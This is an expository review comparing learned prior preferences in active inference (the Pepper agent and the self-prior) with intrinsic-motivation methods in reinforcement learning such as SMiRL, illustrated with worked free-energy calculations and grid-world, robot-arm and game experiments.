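# Learned preferences in active inference compared with intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning

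## Background: agents without a reward and the quantities that describe them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of a numerical reward. A designer normally supplies that reward, such as points in a game or the distance a walking robot covers. An agent without a reward must still choose actions, so it needs another way to rank them. We can then ask which outcomes the agent comes to prefer, meaning only that its choices steer towards those outcomes and away from others.

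Research on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning replaces the missing reward with an intrinsic reward, a number that the agent computes from its own data, model or policy by a fixed formula. Active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience, instead gives the agent a probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preference, and treats more probable outcomes as more desirable. A person specifies this distribution in most applications, but in a smaller line of work the agent estimates it from its own experience, and it is then called a learned preference.

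### States, policies and ways to measure them

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom. The standard way to describe its situation is as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions (stay, or drive to another room), and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. These probabilities depend on nothing earlier. The usual definition also includes a reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Active inference papers also use "policy" to mean a sequence of future actions. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference* that the two meanings coincide only when the sequence is one action long.

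The robot may not know which room it is in. Suppose it has only a floor sensor that reads "hard" or "soft". The room is a hidden state, and the reading is an observation. The sensor always reads "hard" on the kitchen tiles and "soft" on the bedroom carpet. In the hall, which has a rug, it gives each reading half the time. The robot can use these readings to form a belief, which is a probability for each room.

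Now let the robot wander, and suppose that over an episode (one run from start to finish) it spends half its time in the kitchen and a quarter in each of the other rooms. Those fractions are its state marginal. Four quantities recur in this field, and the example gives each a value:

- Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. Here it is 1.04 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An equal split between three rooms would give the maximum, 1.10.
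- KL divergence, KL(p || q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one distribution is from another. From the robot's marginal to the equal split it is 0.06 nats. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping them generally changes the value.
- Mutual information, I(o; s), is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another. A floor reading cuts uncertainty about the room from 1.04 to 0.55 nats, so the mutual information is 0.49.
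- Surprise, −log p(o), is large for observations that a model makes improbable.

### What "reward-free" can mean

Here, an agent is reward-free if neither the environment nor a designer gives it a task reward, even if it computes a reward internally. Researchers use the term in work with rather different aims.

In one body of work, the agent explores to prepare for a task whose reward it sees only later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first collects a dataset, which must be good enough to optimise any number of reward functions without further data, even if someone picks each new reward after seeing earlier results. The algorithm goes through every state and time step, gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and then gathers data by choosing at random among the resulting policies. *On Reward-Free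 Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) measures such methods by how many episodes of exploration they need before they can produce a near-optimal policy for the revealed reward.

Other researchers have no later task in mind. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, puts an intrinsic objective at the top of the hierarchy and treats food and water as means to it, so an animal drinks in order to keep exploring. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) shows that the choice of objective matters a good deal. It compares three agents in a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, an agent at zero energy could no longer move, and an agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. An agent that maximised the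 variety of its future paths travelled between both sources. An active inference agent, whose preference was uniform except for a low probability on zero energy, mostly stayed around one source, which satisfied both its preferences and its drive to gain information. An agent that maximised empowerment, the largest mutual information it could create between its actions and later states, behaved much like the active inference agent.

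The idea of behaviour for its own sake came from psychology. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, start from Ryan and Deci's 2000 definition: doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". An internal motive can still be extrinsic, as when a child does homework to get a dream job later. In computing, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward learning progress, measured as the fall in prediction error on the same situation after the predictor updates. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, set out a typology of such formulas, which their follow-up paper sorts into three classes. Knowledge-based measures compare what happens with what the agent expected, and include novelty, information gain and empowerment. Competence-based measures assess how nearly the agent reaches goals it sets itself. Morphological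 measures compare signals that arrive at the same moment, for instance by how closely they move together. In all three classes, the formula must ignore what the signals mean, so it can reward a search for surprise but not a search for food. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, doubt that the line is this sharp and describe a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals.

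Familiarity motivation, one entry in the typology, is close to learned preferences. It rewards the agent more when its prediction error is smaller, so the agent seeks out what it already predicts well. Oudeyer and Kaplan count it as intrinsic even though it does not typically make an organism explore.

The last use of "reward-free" is in active inference. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that start without preferences, learn which outcomes they can achieve, and come to prefer those. They add that such an agent can settle in a niche that minimises reward, which may look perverse from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

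### Active inference: one free energy for perceiving, another for planning

An active inference agent carries a generative model, a joint distribution p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s) over observations and hidden states. For the robot, p(o|s) records how the sensor behaves in each room, and p(s) is the belief about the room before the reading. Perception means finding a belief Q(s) that accounts for an observation. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, the posterior p(s|o), but with many states this becomes too costly to compute. The agent instead adjusts Q to minimise the variational free energy:

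F = KL( Q(s) || p(s|o) ) − log p(o)

The last term is the surprise. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal exactly when Q equals the posterior. F can also be written as complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief explains the observation), and the agent can compute both without knowing the posterior. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that in a world as small as the food grid, minimising F is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule.

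Planning is harder because the observations have not arrived yet. For each candidate policy the agent predicts a distribution over states, Q(s), and over observations, Q(o), and then computes an expected free energy, G. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give it in two forms. With a capital P for the prior preference, to keep it apart from the generative model p, they are:

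G = −E[log P(o)] − I(o; s)

G = KL( Q(o) || P(o) ) + E[H(p(o|s))]

In the first form the agent lowers G by reaching preferred outcomes and by information gain, here the mutual information between future observations and hidden states. The terms of the second form go by the names of risk, the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes, and ambiguity, the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the state. To see that the forms agree, write the mutual information as I(o; s) = H(Q(o)) − E[H(p(o|s))] and substitute:

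G = −E[log P(o)] − H(Q(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

= E[log Q(o) − log P(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))] = KL( Q(o) || P(o) ) + E[H(p(o|s))]

The equality assumes exact inference. For an approximate posterior, Sajid and colleagues replace it with an inequality in which G, as they define it, is at least as large as the first form.

The agent picks a policy with probability proportional to exp(−G), carries out the policy's first action and plans again. The table compares two policies for the robot, wandering as before or driving to the kitchen and stopping there. In the upper rows, the robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to the hard-floor reading. In the lower rows, it has no preference between the readings.

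| P(hard) | Plan | −E[log P(o)] | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wander | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | Kitchen | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | Wander | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Kitchen | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

With the strong preference, the robot goes to the kitchen, although it learns nothing there. With the flat preference, the first term is the same for every plan, so the robot chooses by information gain alone and wanders. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) makes the general point that without preferences, only the pursuit of information remains. That information may be about hidden states, as here, or about the model's parameters. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls information gain about states "salience" and information gain about parameters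 "novelty".

Minimising either F or G does not commit an agent to minimising the other, although the two look alike. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes them as fundamentally different kinds of quantity. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separated the framework into inference, action selection and objective, and showed that other intrinsic motivations, including empowerment, can replace expected free energy while much of the rest stays intact. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for minimising expected free energy leaves its exact form open, and they chose a form that yields both exploration and the pursuit of preferences. G can therefore be compared with the intrinsic rewards of reinforcement learning as one candidate objective among several.

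Papers also differ over what the preference covers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) defines it over hidden states, which changes the risk to KL( Q(s) || P(s) ) and leaves the ambiguity as it was, so the same name now refers to a different quantity. A robot that prefers the reading "hard" has no reason to care whether the kitchen or the hall produced it, but a robot that prefers the kitchen does. The derivation above also fails, because the new risk term contains the entropy of states, which does not combine with the ambiguity to give mutual information. The two versions agree if each state always produces a distinct observation.

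### Where the preferences usually come from

Most of this literature takes P(o) as given. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a worked example of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. They chose preference weights of 3 for observing the reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for a loss. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), the common alternative is to borrow the reward signal of an existing reinforcement learning environment and make high reward the preferred observation.

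Sajid and colleagues present replacing a reward with a preference as a way round the difficulty of designing reward functions, which can teach an agent the wrong behaviour if they are badly specified. Torresan and colleagues reply, in effect, that writing down a preference distribution is designing a reward function. They seem to be right about preferences set by hand, since Sajid and colleagues themselves obtain P(o) by exponentiating a utility for each outcome and normalising, so the log preference is the utility up to a constant. Sajid and colleagues do see one difference in behaviour, which is that an agent matching a distribution visits outcomes in proportion to their probability, while an agent maximising reward stays with the best one.

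In experiments by Torresan and colleagues, the designer's choice of preference affected both how reliably agents reached a goal and what they learned. The agents had to cross a 3×3 grid from corner to corner in episodes of five steps, without knowing beforehand what their actions did. Ten agents had a separate preference for each time step, with nearly all the probability on one target, and from the eighth episode on all ten reached the goal every time. Agents with a single preference for the whole episode were slower and less reliable. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before it recovered, and afterwards at least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes. But they found all six routes to the goal and learned more about how the grid worked, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help if something blocked a route.

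The objection that preferences are rewards under another name is much weaker only when nobody specifies the preferences, P(o), by hand. Torresan and colleagues say that active inference agents cannot in general learn what they should do, and cite two exceptions. In one, the agent learns its preferences from the behaviour of experts. In the other, the agent has no expert or reward and builds P(o) from a running count of what it has encountered, though a designer still decides which variables it counts.

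## Pepper: an agent that comes to prefer what it has seen

The simplest way for an agent to turn a running count of outcomes into prior preferences is to divide each outcome's count by the total. The agent then plans to reach the outcomes it has seen most often. Sajid and colleagues tried this on a small grid in their 2019 comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning. Two of them, Noor Sajid and Karl Friston, later worked with others to build this method into Pepper, an agent that learns from images.

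Both agents store their counts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. With three possible outcomes it has three parameters, c₁, c₂ and c₃. If all three equal 1, every way of dividing preference among the outcomes is equally likely. When the agent then observes outcome i, Bayes' rule comes down to adding 1 to cᵢ. The average preference under the updated distribution is

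P(i) = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

The larger the total of the counts, the less each observation changes the preference. A single observation moves a preference from 0.33 to 0.50 when the counts are 1, 1 and 1, but only to 0.34 when they are 100, 100 and 100.

### Agents that seek holes or Frisbees

The 2019 experiments used a 3×3 version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses ice to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The agent starts in the top left square, and the Frisbee and the hole are each three moves away. At every step the agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. An agent that reaches the Frisbee or the hole stays there and keeps receiving the same observation until step 15.

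Sajid and colleagues first set the agent's preferences by hand, at 4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, which made the Frisbee e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole under those preferences. An agent with these preferences reached the Frisbee almost every time. An agent with flat preferences that it could not change reached it about half the time. This is sensible for an agent that seeks only information, because falling into the hole reveals the Frisbee's location just as well as reaching it does.

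The researchers then let the agent learn. They set every preference count to 1, and they also put counts, starting at 5, on the likelihood, p(o|s). Switching the two kinds of learning on separately showed what each contributed:

- With only the likelihood to learn, the agent explored. In 15 runs it covered unvisited squares without retracing its steps, and it kept finding new routes in later episodes.
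- With only the preferences to learn, the agent settled on whatever had happened to it. Agents that had repeatedly fallen into the hole came to seek the hole, and agents that had repeatedly found the Frisbee came to seek the Frisbee.
- With both to learn, the agent was at first drawn to every square, because uncertainty about the counts adds to the information it can expect to gain. After five episodes it went straight to the hole.

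The agent came to prefer the hole because it encountered the hole first and nothing marked it as bad. The score there was "negative", but that was only a label until some preference gave it a low probability. The design of the grid also sped up the learning of this preference. An agent that reaches the hole at step 4 collects 12 observations of it in a single episode, against three of neutral ice, and cannot go on to see the Frisbee.

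The agent kept separate counts for each time step, so it learned both which outcomes to expect and when. It came to prefer safe ice for the first three steps and its destination from the fourth. Without this learning, a designer would have had to work out the schedule by hand.

The agent has a table with large numbers in the column for holes, and its planner favours outcomes with large numbers. Sajid and colleagues describe this simple calculation as the agent concluding that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes. They regard both the hole-seeking and the Frisbee-seeking agent as successful, because they define success as learning a consistent set of behaviours and maintaining it.

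### How Pepper works

On the 3×3 grid, the researchers wrote most of the agent's model themselves, which is impractical when the agent sees only pixels. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas, Zakharov and colleagues (2021) therefore had Pepper learn its model before it learned any preferences.

**Learning the world model.** Pepper extends DreamerV2, a reinforcement learning system that learns to predict the consequences of its actions. A recurrent network summarises everything so far in a vector, h. From h alone, the model predicts the current latent state, s, which is the network's code for the situation. This prediction is written Q(s|h). Once the image, o, arrives, the model corrects the prediction to Q(s|h, o). In the FrozenLake experiments, the latent state had 50 dimensions with 64 categories. Two more networks reconstruct the image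 and a "reward" from the latent state. Training improves these reconstructions and reduces the KL divergence between the corrected estimate and the predicted one.

The word "reward" is misleading here because it refers to a category that indicates what kind of tile the agent is on and carries no payoff.

Pepper gathered its training data with an existing exploration method, Plan2Explore, which gives the agent an intrinsic reward for going where an ensemble of networks disagrees. This exploration bonus therefore determined what the model learned before the agent formed any preferences. Pepper is still reward-free because the bonus came from the agent's own networks, but counting is not its only source of motivation. After training, the researchers froze the networks, leaving only the preference counts able to change. They could therefore attribute any later change in an agent's behaviour to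 the counts.

To plan each step, Pepper draws random action sequences and uses the model to predict where each would lead over the next 15 steps. It adds up the expected free energy, G, along each predicted path, picks the sequence with the lowest total, takes an action and plans again. Pepper leaves out the part of DreamerV2 that learns a policy, which made it slow to act. The experiments took 1,344 hours of computing on graphics processors.

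Pepper comes in two versions, which differ in what the counts cover. One learns preferences over reward categories, P(r), and the other over latent states, P(s). Write θ for the parameters of the world model. The two versions minimise, in turn:

G = −E[log P(r)] − I(o; s) − I(o; θ | s)

G = KL( Q(s) || P(s) ) + E[H(p(o|s))] − I(o; θ | s)

Apart from the last term, these are the two forms of expected free energy given earlier, with the preference placed on reward categories in one and on states in the other. The last term is the information gain about the model's parameters, which Pepper estimates from the variation between the predictions of five networks. Because the networks are frozen, visiting an unfamiliar place cannot reduce this variation, so the agent's attraction to the place does not fade with experience as curiosity normally would. The agent overcomes this attraction only when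 its preferences grow strong enough to outweigh it.

**Learning the preferences.** Two loops run at different speeds. Within an episode, the preferences stay fixed and guide the agent's actions. Between episodes, the agent updates its counts from the data it has just gathered, and the new counts guide the next episode. For reward categories the update is

cᵢ ← cᵢ + α rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the agent observed category i and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate. For latent states the rule is the same, with a count for each category of each dimension. The researchers compare the update to Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, and the pause between episodes to sleep.

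Suppose that α is 1 and there are three categories, neutral, sub-goal and goal. In its first episode the agent sees eight neutral tiles, two sub-goal tiles and no goal tiles. The table gives its preferences and the amount each category adds to G, −log P. The last row assumes ten episodes with these same counts.

| Episodes | Counts (neutral, sub-goal, goal) | Preferences | Costs in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
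| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 |
| 1 | 9, 3, 1 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.37, 1.47, 2.56 |
| 10 | 81, 21, 1 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.24, 1.59, 4.63 |

The goal tile became steadily less attractive only because the other counts grew, not because the agent ever had a bad experience with one. The difference in log preference between two categories is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, so after one episode the log preference for the goal tile is log 9, or about 2.2 nats, lower than for a neutral tile. The agent will choose a goal tile over a neutral one only if it expects to gain at least that much more information there. After ten episodes the gap is 4.4 nats.

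Pepper sometimes uses Thompson sampling instead of these averages. The agent draws a preference distribution from the Dirichlet and plans as if it were correct. With counts of 9, 3 and 1, the sampled preference for neutral tiles averages 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.12. After ten episodes, the standard deviation is 0.04. Sampling therefore varies the agent's behaviour early on but has very little effect later. For the cost of reward categories, however, the implementation notes describe the simpler method of normalising the counts.

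### Preferences on a changing lake

The main experiments used a 16×16 FrozenLake. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues removed the original payoffs, which were 10 for the goal and −0.25 for a hole, and added a sub-goal tile. They expected preferences to depend on how stable the world was, so they varied how often the tile layout changed. At 0% volatility it never changed. At 25, 50 and 75% it changed every 40, 20 and 10 steps respectively, and at 100% it changed at every step. At each level, ten agents with different random seeds ran for 50 episodes of 50 steps.

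The researchers measured exploration by comparing an agent's paths in different episodes using the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest gap between any position on one path and the nearest position on the other. If one path never leaves a corner and the other wanders ten tiles away from it, the distance is ten. A low value means the agent repeats itself, which the researchers interpret as satisfying its preferences, and a high value means it explores.

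With preferences over latent states, the distance rose and then fell as volatility increased. On the unchanging lake, the agents stayed in a small patch, and one agent's counts accumulated on a single category, number 25 of 64. Exploration was greatest at 50% volatility, where agents tended to take long paths away from their starting point. At 100%, they became repetitive again. They had learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one or the other depending on where they started, regardless of how the map changed.

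Part of the rise may come from the starting place, which was the same in every episode on the unchanging lake but varied on the changing lakes. Two agents that never move but start ten tiles apart have a Hausdorff distance of ten. An agent that tours the whole lake by the same route every time scores zero. The comparison between the unchanging lake and the others therefore mixes the effect of volatility with that of the starting place. The fall between 50% and 100% does not have this problem, since the starting place varied at both levels.

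The percentages are also easy to misread. The peak at "50% volatility" corresponds to a change every 20 steps, which is only two changes in a 50-step episode. A change every 10 steps gives four or five, and the range extends to a change at every step.

An agent that minimised expected free energy without learning preferences also explored more when the lake changed, because there was more uncertainty to resolve. So learned preferences cannot explain all of the rise in exploration. The return to repetition at 100% is better evidence that they matter, since a clear return is reported only for agents with preferences over states.

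The researchers compare this result to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a screen showing random images holds the attention of an agent that seeks surprise. Pepper ignored the noise. In the agents at 100% volatility, the corrected estimates of the latent state varied more than the predicted ones, which the researchers attribute to the map changing after each move. They suggest that this variation caused the switch from exploration to repetition. It may also have helped that Pepper updates its state counts with the predicted state instead of the corrected one, so the latest random image does not enter the count directly. The image can still have an influence later, through the summary of the history.

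The risk term, KL( Q(s) || P(s) ), may also add some exploration. Torresan and colleagues noticed in their experiments with hand-set preferences that agents sometimes gave a good score to action sequences they had rarely tried, even though these did not lead to the goal. Suppose an agent assigns preferences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three states. A plan that is certain to end in the second state has a risk of 3.00 nats, while a plan that could end in any of the three with equal probability has a risk of only 0.93. The lower risk favours the uncertain plan over the one that is sure to end in the wrong place. Pepper's objective includes the same term for latent states, and a changing map makes predictions less certain, so some of the exploration on the changing lakes could come from this term. The experiments did not separate its effect from those of the other terms.

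Preferences over reward categories had weaker effects. Some agents came to prefer sub-goal tiles to neutral ones, but the learned preferences did not differ clearly between stable and volatile lakes. Exploration increased with volatility, but agents did not clearly return to repetitive behaviour at 100% volatility. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to the small number of categories and the large number of neutral tiles. An agent on a mostly neutral lake will mostly count neutral tiles, whether or not the tiles are rearranged. They conclude that preference learning needs a rich set of categories to produce distinct kinds of behaviour. Latent states offer a much richer set, but a state labelled "category 25" is harder for a person to interpret than "neutral tile".

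In a further test, five agents kept only the counts from their five most recent episodes. On the unchanging lake, one agent gradually lost its preference for category 24 and acquired one for category 11. The inverted U also disappeared, and exploration instead increased slightly and steadily with volatility. The agents kept exploring because no preference had time to become strong, which suggests that the lasting influence of early experience in the main experiments depended on keeping every count.

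### Staring at grey walls

The second environment, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The agent started in a random place and received 32×32-pixel images of the room, along with a number for the tile it was standing on (1 for red, 2 for green). In the volatile condition, the floor alternated every ten steps between its original pattern and a random one. Three agents ran for 50 episodes of 200 steps.

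The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, as measured by the share of grey, red and green in the images they received. Agents that started next to a wall stayed there. This happened with preferences over latent states and with preferences over reward categories.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues give three reasons: preferences for grey walls accumulated quickly, the room offered few distinct states, and the world model could predict future views well. Together these create a feedback loop. The agent often sees walls in a small room, so their counts grow early. The planner then favours action sequences that keep a wall in view, which a good model can identify reliably. Each episode spent at a wall adds to the same counts.

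The result for reward categories is harder to explain in this way, because the number the agent received described the floor and not the walls. Perhaps those agents had learned to stay put and happened to be facing a wall. The experiment used three agents and a measure based on the colours in view, so it cannot distinguish a preference for walls from a preference for standing still.

Whatever the cause, TileWorld shows the difference between learned preferences and curiosity more clearly than the lake does. Pepper's objective still included two terms that reward information, and the floor kept changing, so there was something new to see. But the accumulated preferences outweighed those terms. Nobody had given the agents a preference for walls, and pursuing walls wasn't useful.

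Sajid, Tigas and colleagues present the experiments as a test of face validity, meaning that the mechanism behaves as designed. The results support this, since counts grew where experience was repetitive and changed what the agents did. But the worlds were small, and every agent in the comparison minimised some form of expected free energy. The experiments do not show whether Pepper would explore better or worse than a reinforcement learning agent with an intrinsic reward, or whether its preferences would help with any later task. The researchers also warn that preferences could fail to match the agent's observations if the world model is poor, and that designers lose control over behaviour when they give up the reward function.

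### Later work

Sajid, Tigas and Friston (2022), in *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, returned to the modified FrozenLake with a fixed world model and found the same broad pattern. Agents on a stable lake accumulated confident preferences and acted to satisfy them, while agents on a volatile lake remained uncertain about their preferences and explored. The researchers describe the learned preferences as dependent on context and give the example of a person who wears a raincoat in the rain and takes it off indoors. The result adds some confidence in the mechanism, but it comes from the same researchers and the same kind of environment. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

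*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026) extends the idea of learned preferences to an agent that learns from expert demonstrations as well as from its own interaction with the world. The demonstrations let a person influence what the agent comes to prefer, which Pepper does not allow, so the paper does not test whether counting works on its own. Torresan and colleagues list using a Dirichlet distribution to learn preferences in different environments as a question for future research.

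## Seeking the familiar: the self-prior and surprise-minimising reinforcement learning

Pepper counts how often it meets each of a small set of categories. Counting works badly on raw sensory data, because a camera image or a pattern of pressure on the skin almost never repeats exactly. A density model, which is a learned estimate of how often the agent meets each state or observation, avoids this problem because it can give a sensible value to an observation that only resembles earlier ones. The self-prior, from active inference, and SMiRL ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning") both fit a density model to the agent's own experience and then seek whatever is likely under the model.

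### An arm that reaches for a sticker

In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why an infant reaches for something stuck to its arm when nobody rewards it. They propose that the infant has learned what its body normally feels like and acts to restore that feeling. The self-prior is the learned density over past observations, which the agent uses as a prior preference.

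To make room for it, they divide the preferences in expected free energy into two parts. Some observations, u, matter for survival, such as a battery level, and these keep a preference that a designer fixes. Others, v, such as touch on the arm, can vary harmlessly, and for these the agent uses the self-prior. If the two parts are independent, their logarithms add:

G ≈ −E[log P_fixed(u)] − E[log P_self(v)] − I(o; s) − H(a | s)

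The second term rewards familiarity, and the third, the usual information gain, rewards novelty. The last term, the entropy of the agent's actions, favours varied behaviour. Kim and colleagues left out the first term in all their experiments, so no preference set by a designer could explain what the agent did.

Their smaller simulation has a right hand with five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3, with a touch sensor at each. An observation combines the position of the hand with the state of the three sensors, which gives 40 possibilities. At each step the hand stays put or moves one place, and the agent compares all 81 sequences of four moves. Kim and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of how the arm works, so only its preference could change. That preference is a table of how often each observation has occurred, and it starts uniform.

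An untrained agent did not respond to a sticker. Kim and colleagues then had the hand move at random for 10,000 steps on a bare arm. When they put a sticker at position 1 with the hand at position 4, the agent moved its hand to the sticker. When they moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed.

In this simulation, reaching for the sticker makes the sensation familiar but leaves the sticker in place. The sticker presses its sensor wherever the hand is, so when the hand is at 4, the agent feels a touch at 1 with no hand there to cause it, a combination it has never observed. When the hand is at 1, the agent feels a touch under its hand, as it has about 2,000 times before. The table shows how large the difference is, assuming that every observation starts with a count of 1 and that random movement divides the time equally between the five positions. The result of each movement is certain,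 so the penalty for an observation is its surprise, in nats.

| Experience so far | Sticker at | Cost, hand on sticker | Cost, hand elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 steps, bare arm | 1 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| 20,000 more steps, sticker at 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| 20,000 more steps, sticker at 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The lower two rows correspond to a second stage, in which the hand moved at random for another 20,000 steps with a sticker fixed at position 3. Afterwards the agent still reached for a sticker at position 1, but it no longer reached consistently for one at position 3, which it had become used to. Curiosity cannot explain the reaching at either stage, because the agent's model of the arm was already exact and there was nothing left to learn.

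The larger simulation replaces the table with neural networks. Its world model is from the same family as Pepper's. The self-prior is a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density can still be computed. The left forearm has an 80 × 30 grid of touch sensors. The right arm moves at the shoulder and elbow, and the hand also moves up and down. A sticker comes off if the centre of the hand stays within 10 mm of the sticker's centre for ten steps in a row.

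After 2,000 episodes of training, the agent reached for the sticker, kept touching it and removed it. Expected free energy fell as the hand arrived and was lowest once the sticker had gone. Kim and colleagues tested eight trained agents in eight settings each, for 64 tests in total, but the run they show in detail comes from a seed they picked because the reaching was clear. The agent also reached when its hand started away from the arm. To produce this, the self-prior must have combined touch with the position of the arm, since a single touched spot feels the same whether a hand or a sticker causes it.

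It is less clear here than in the small simulation that the agent formed this preference by itself. About half of the episodes it collected included a sticker, but Kim and colleagues trained the self-prior on a selection in which only 5% did, because their training method draws past episodes in random order and so cannot follow a gradual change in what is common. The agent therefore preferred bare skin partly because the researchers had selected mostly episodes without a sticker. If the self-prior had been trained on all the episodes, the agent's drive to remove a sticker would probably have been weaker.

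Kim and colleagues also speculate that a high learning rate for the self-prior might produce compulsive reactions to small changes, while a low rate might produce indifference to new stimuli. The effect appears to be reversed in their small simulation when a sticker stays in place, because the agent stops reaching sooner when the frequencies adapt faster.

### SMiRL: reward for a predictable life

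Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, had earlier built a reinforcement learning agent with a similar preference for the familiar. They start from the observation that living things work to keep their surroundings orderly, as people do when they build houses to shelter from the weather. In most reinforcement learning test environments, little happens until the agent acts, so the agent has to seek out novelty. In the real world, plenty of new things happen without the agent seeking them, and Berseth and colleagues argue that resisting this novelty may be the harder task.

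The agent's reward for arriving in a state is

r(s) = log p_θ(s)

where p_θ is a density with parameters θ, fitted to the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode. To see what this reward achieves, write d for the state marginal. The average cost then splits into two parts:

−E[log p_θ(s)] = H(d) + KL( d || p_θ )

The cost is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the states the agent visits, and the two are equal when the density fits those states perfectly. Maximising the reward lowers this bound.

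The reward depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, which a Markov decision process does not allow. When the robot vacuum cleaner enters the hall, it receives log 0.5, or −0.7, if it has spent half of the episode there. If it has spent only a tenth there, it receives −2.3. Berseth and colleagues therefore add θ and the number of steps so far to the agent's state, so that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply. This also lets the agent learn how its actions will change the density. It can then accept unfamiliar states now to make later ones familiar, for example by building a shelter.

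The density can be crude. In several experiments it was a product of independent distributions, one for each variable, and the agent refitted it from scratch in every episode. For some tasks, Berseth and colleagues first compressed the state with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can reconstruct its input. The autoencoder kept learning across episodes, but the agent still refitted the density over its codes from scratch in each one.

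Surprise-minimising agents were tested in environments where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the shooter game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents trained with two curiosity methods, which reward prediction error, did badly on the same tasks. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and in the cliff and pedestal tasks the humanoid jumped off.

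Berseth and colleagues also predicted where SMiRL should work by comparing the entropy different agents reached with that of a random agent. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered entropy by 11.9 and a curiosity method raised it by only 1.5, so there was far more room to reduce surprise than to add it. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL lowered entropy by 2.9 and the curiosity method raised it by 17.2. They therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

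SMiRL also needed an added novelty bonus when the agent had to go through surprising states to reach stable ones. In one maze, enemies chased the agent until it reached a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to get there. With the bonus, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. A novelty bonus also helped the humanoid keep walking on a treadmill.

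In one smaller experiment, SMiRL's density worked much like a prior preference set by hand. Berseth and colleagues initialised the density with an image of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it.

### What the two systems share

SMiRL uses only the second of the four terms in the formula for the self-prior. If each observation reveals the state, the two methods' familiarity terms have the same form, and any difference in what they favour comes from the data used to estimate the density.

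| | Self-prior | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | E[log P_self(v)], over observations | E[log p_θ(s)], over states |
| Fixed preference | Has a term, unused so far | None |
| Information gain | Has a term | None |
| Varied actions | Has a term | None in the reward |
| Data behind the density | Many episodes | The current episode |
| Effect of actions on the density | Ignored in planning | Included in planning |

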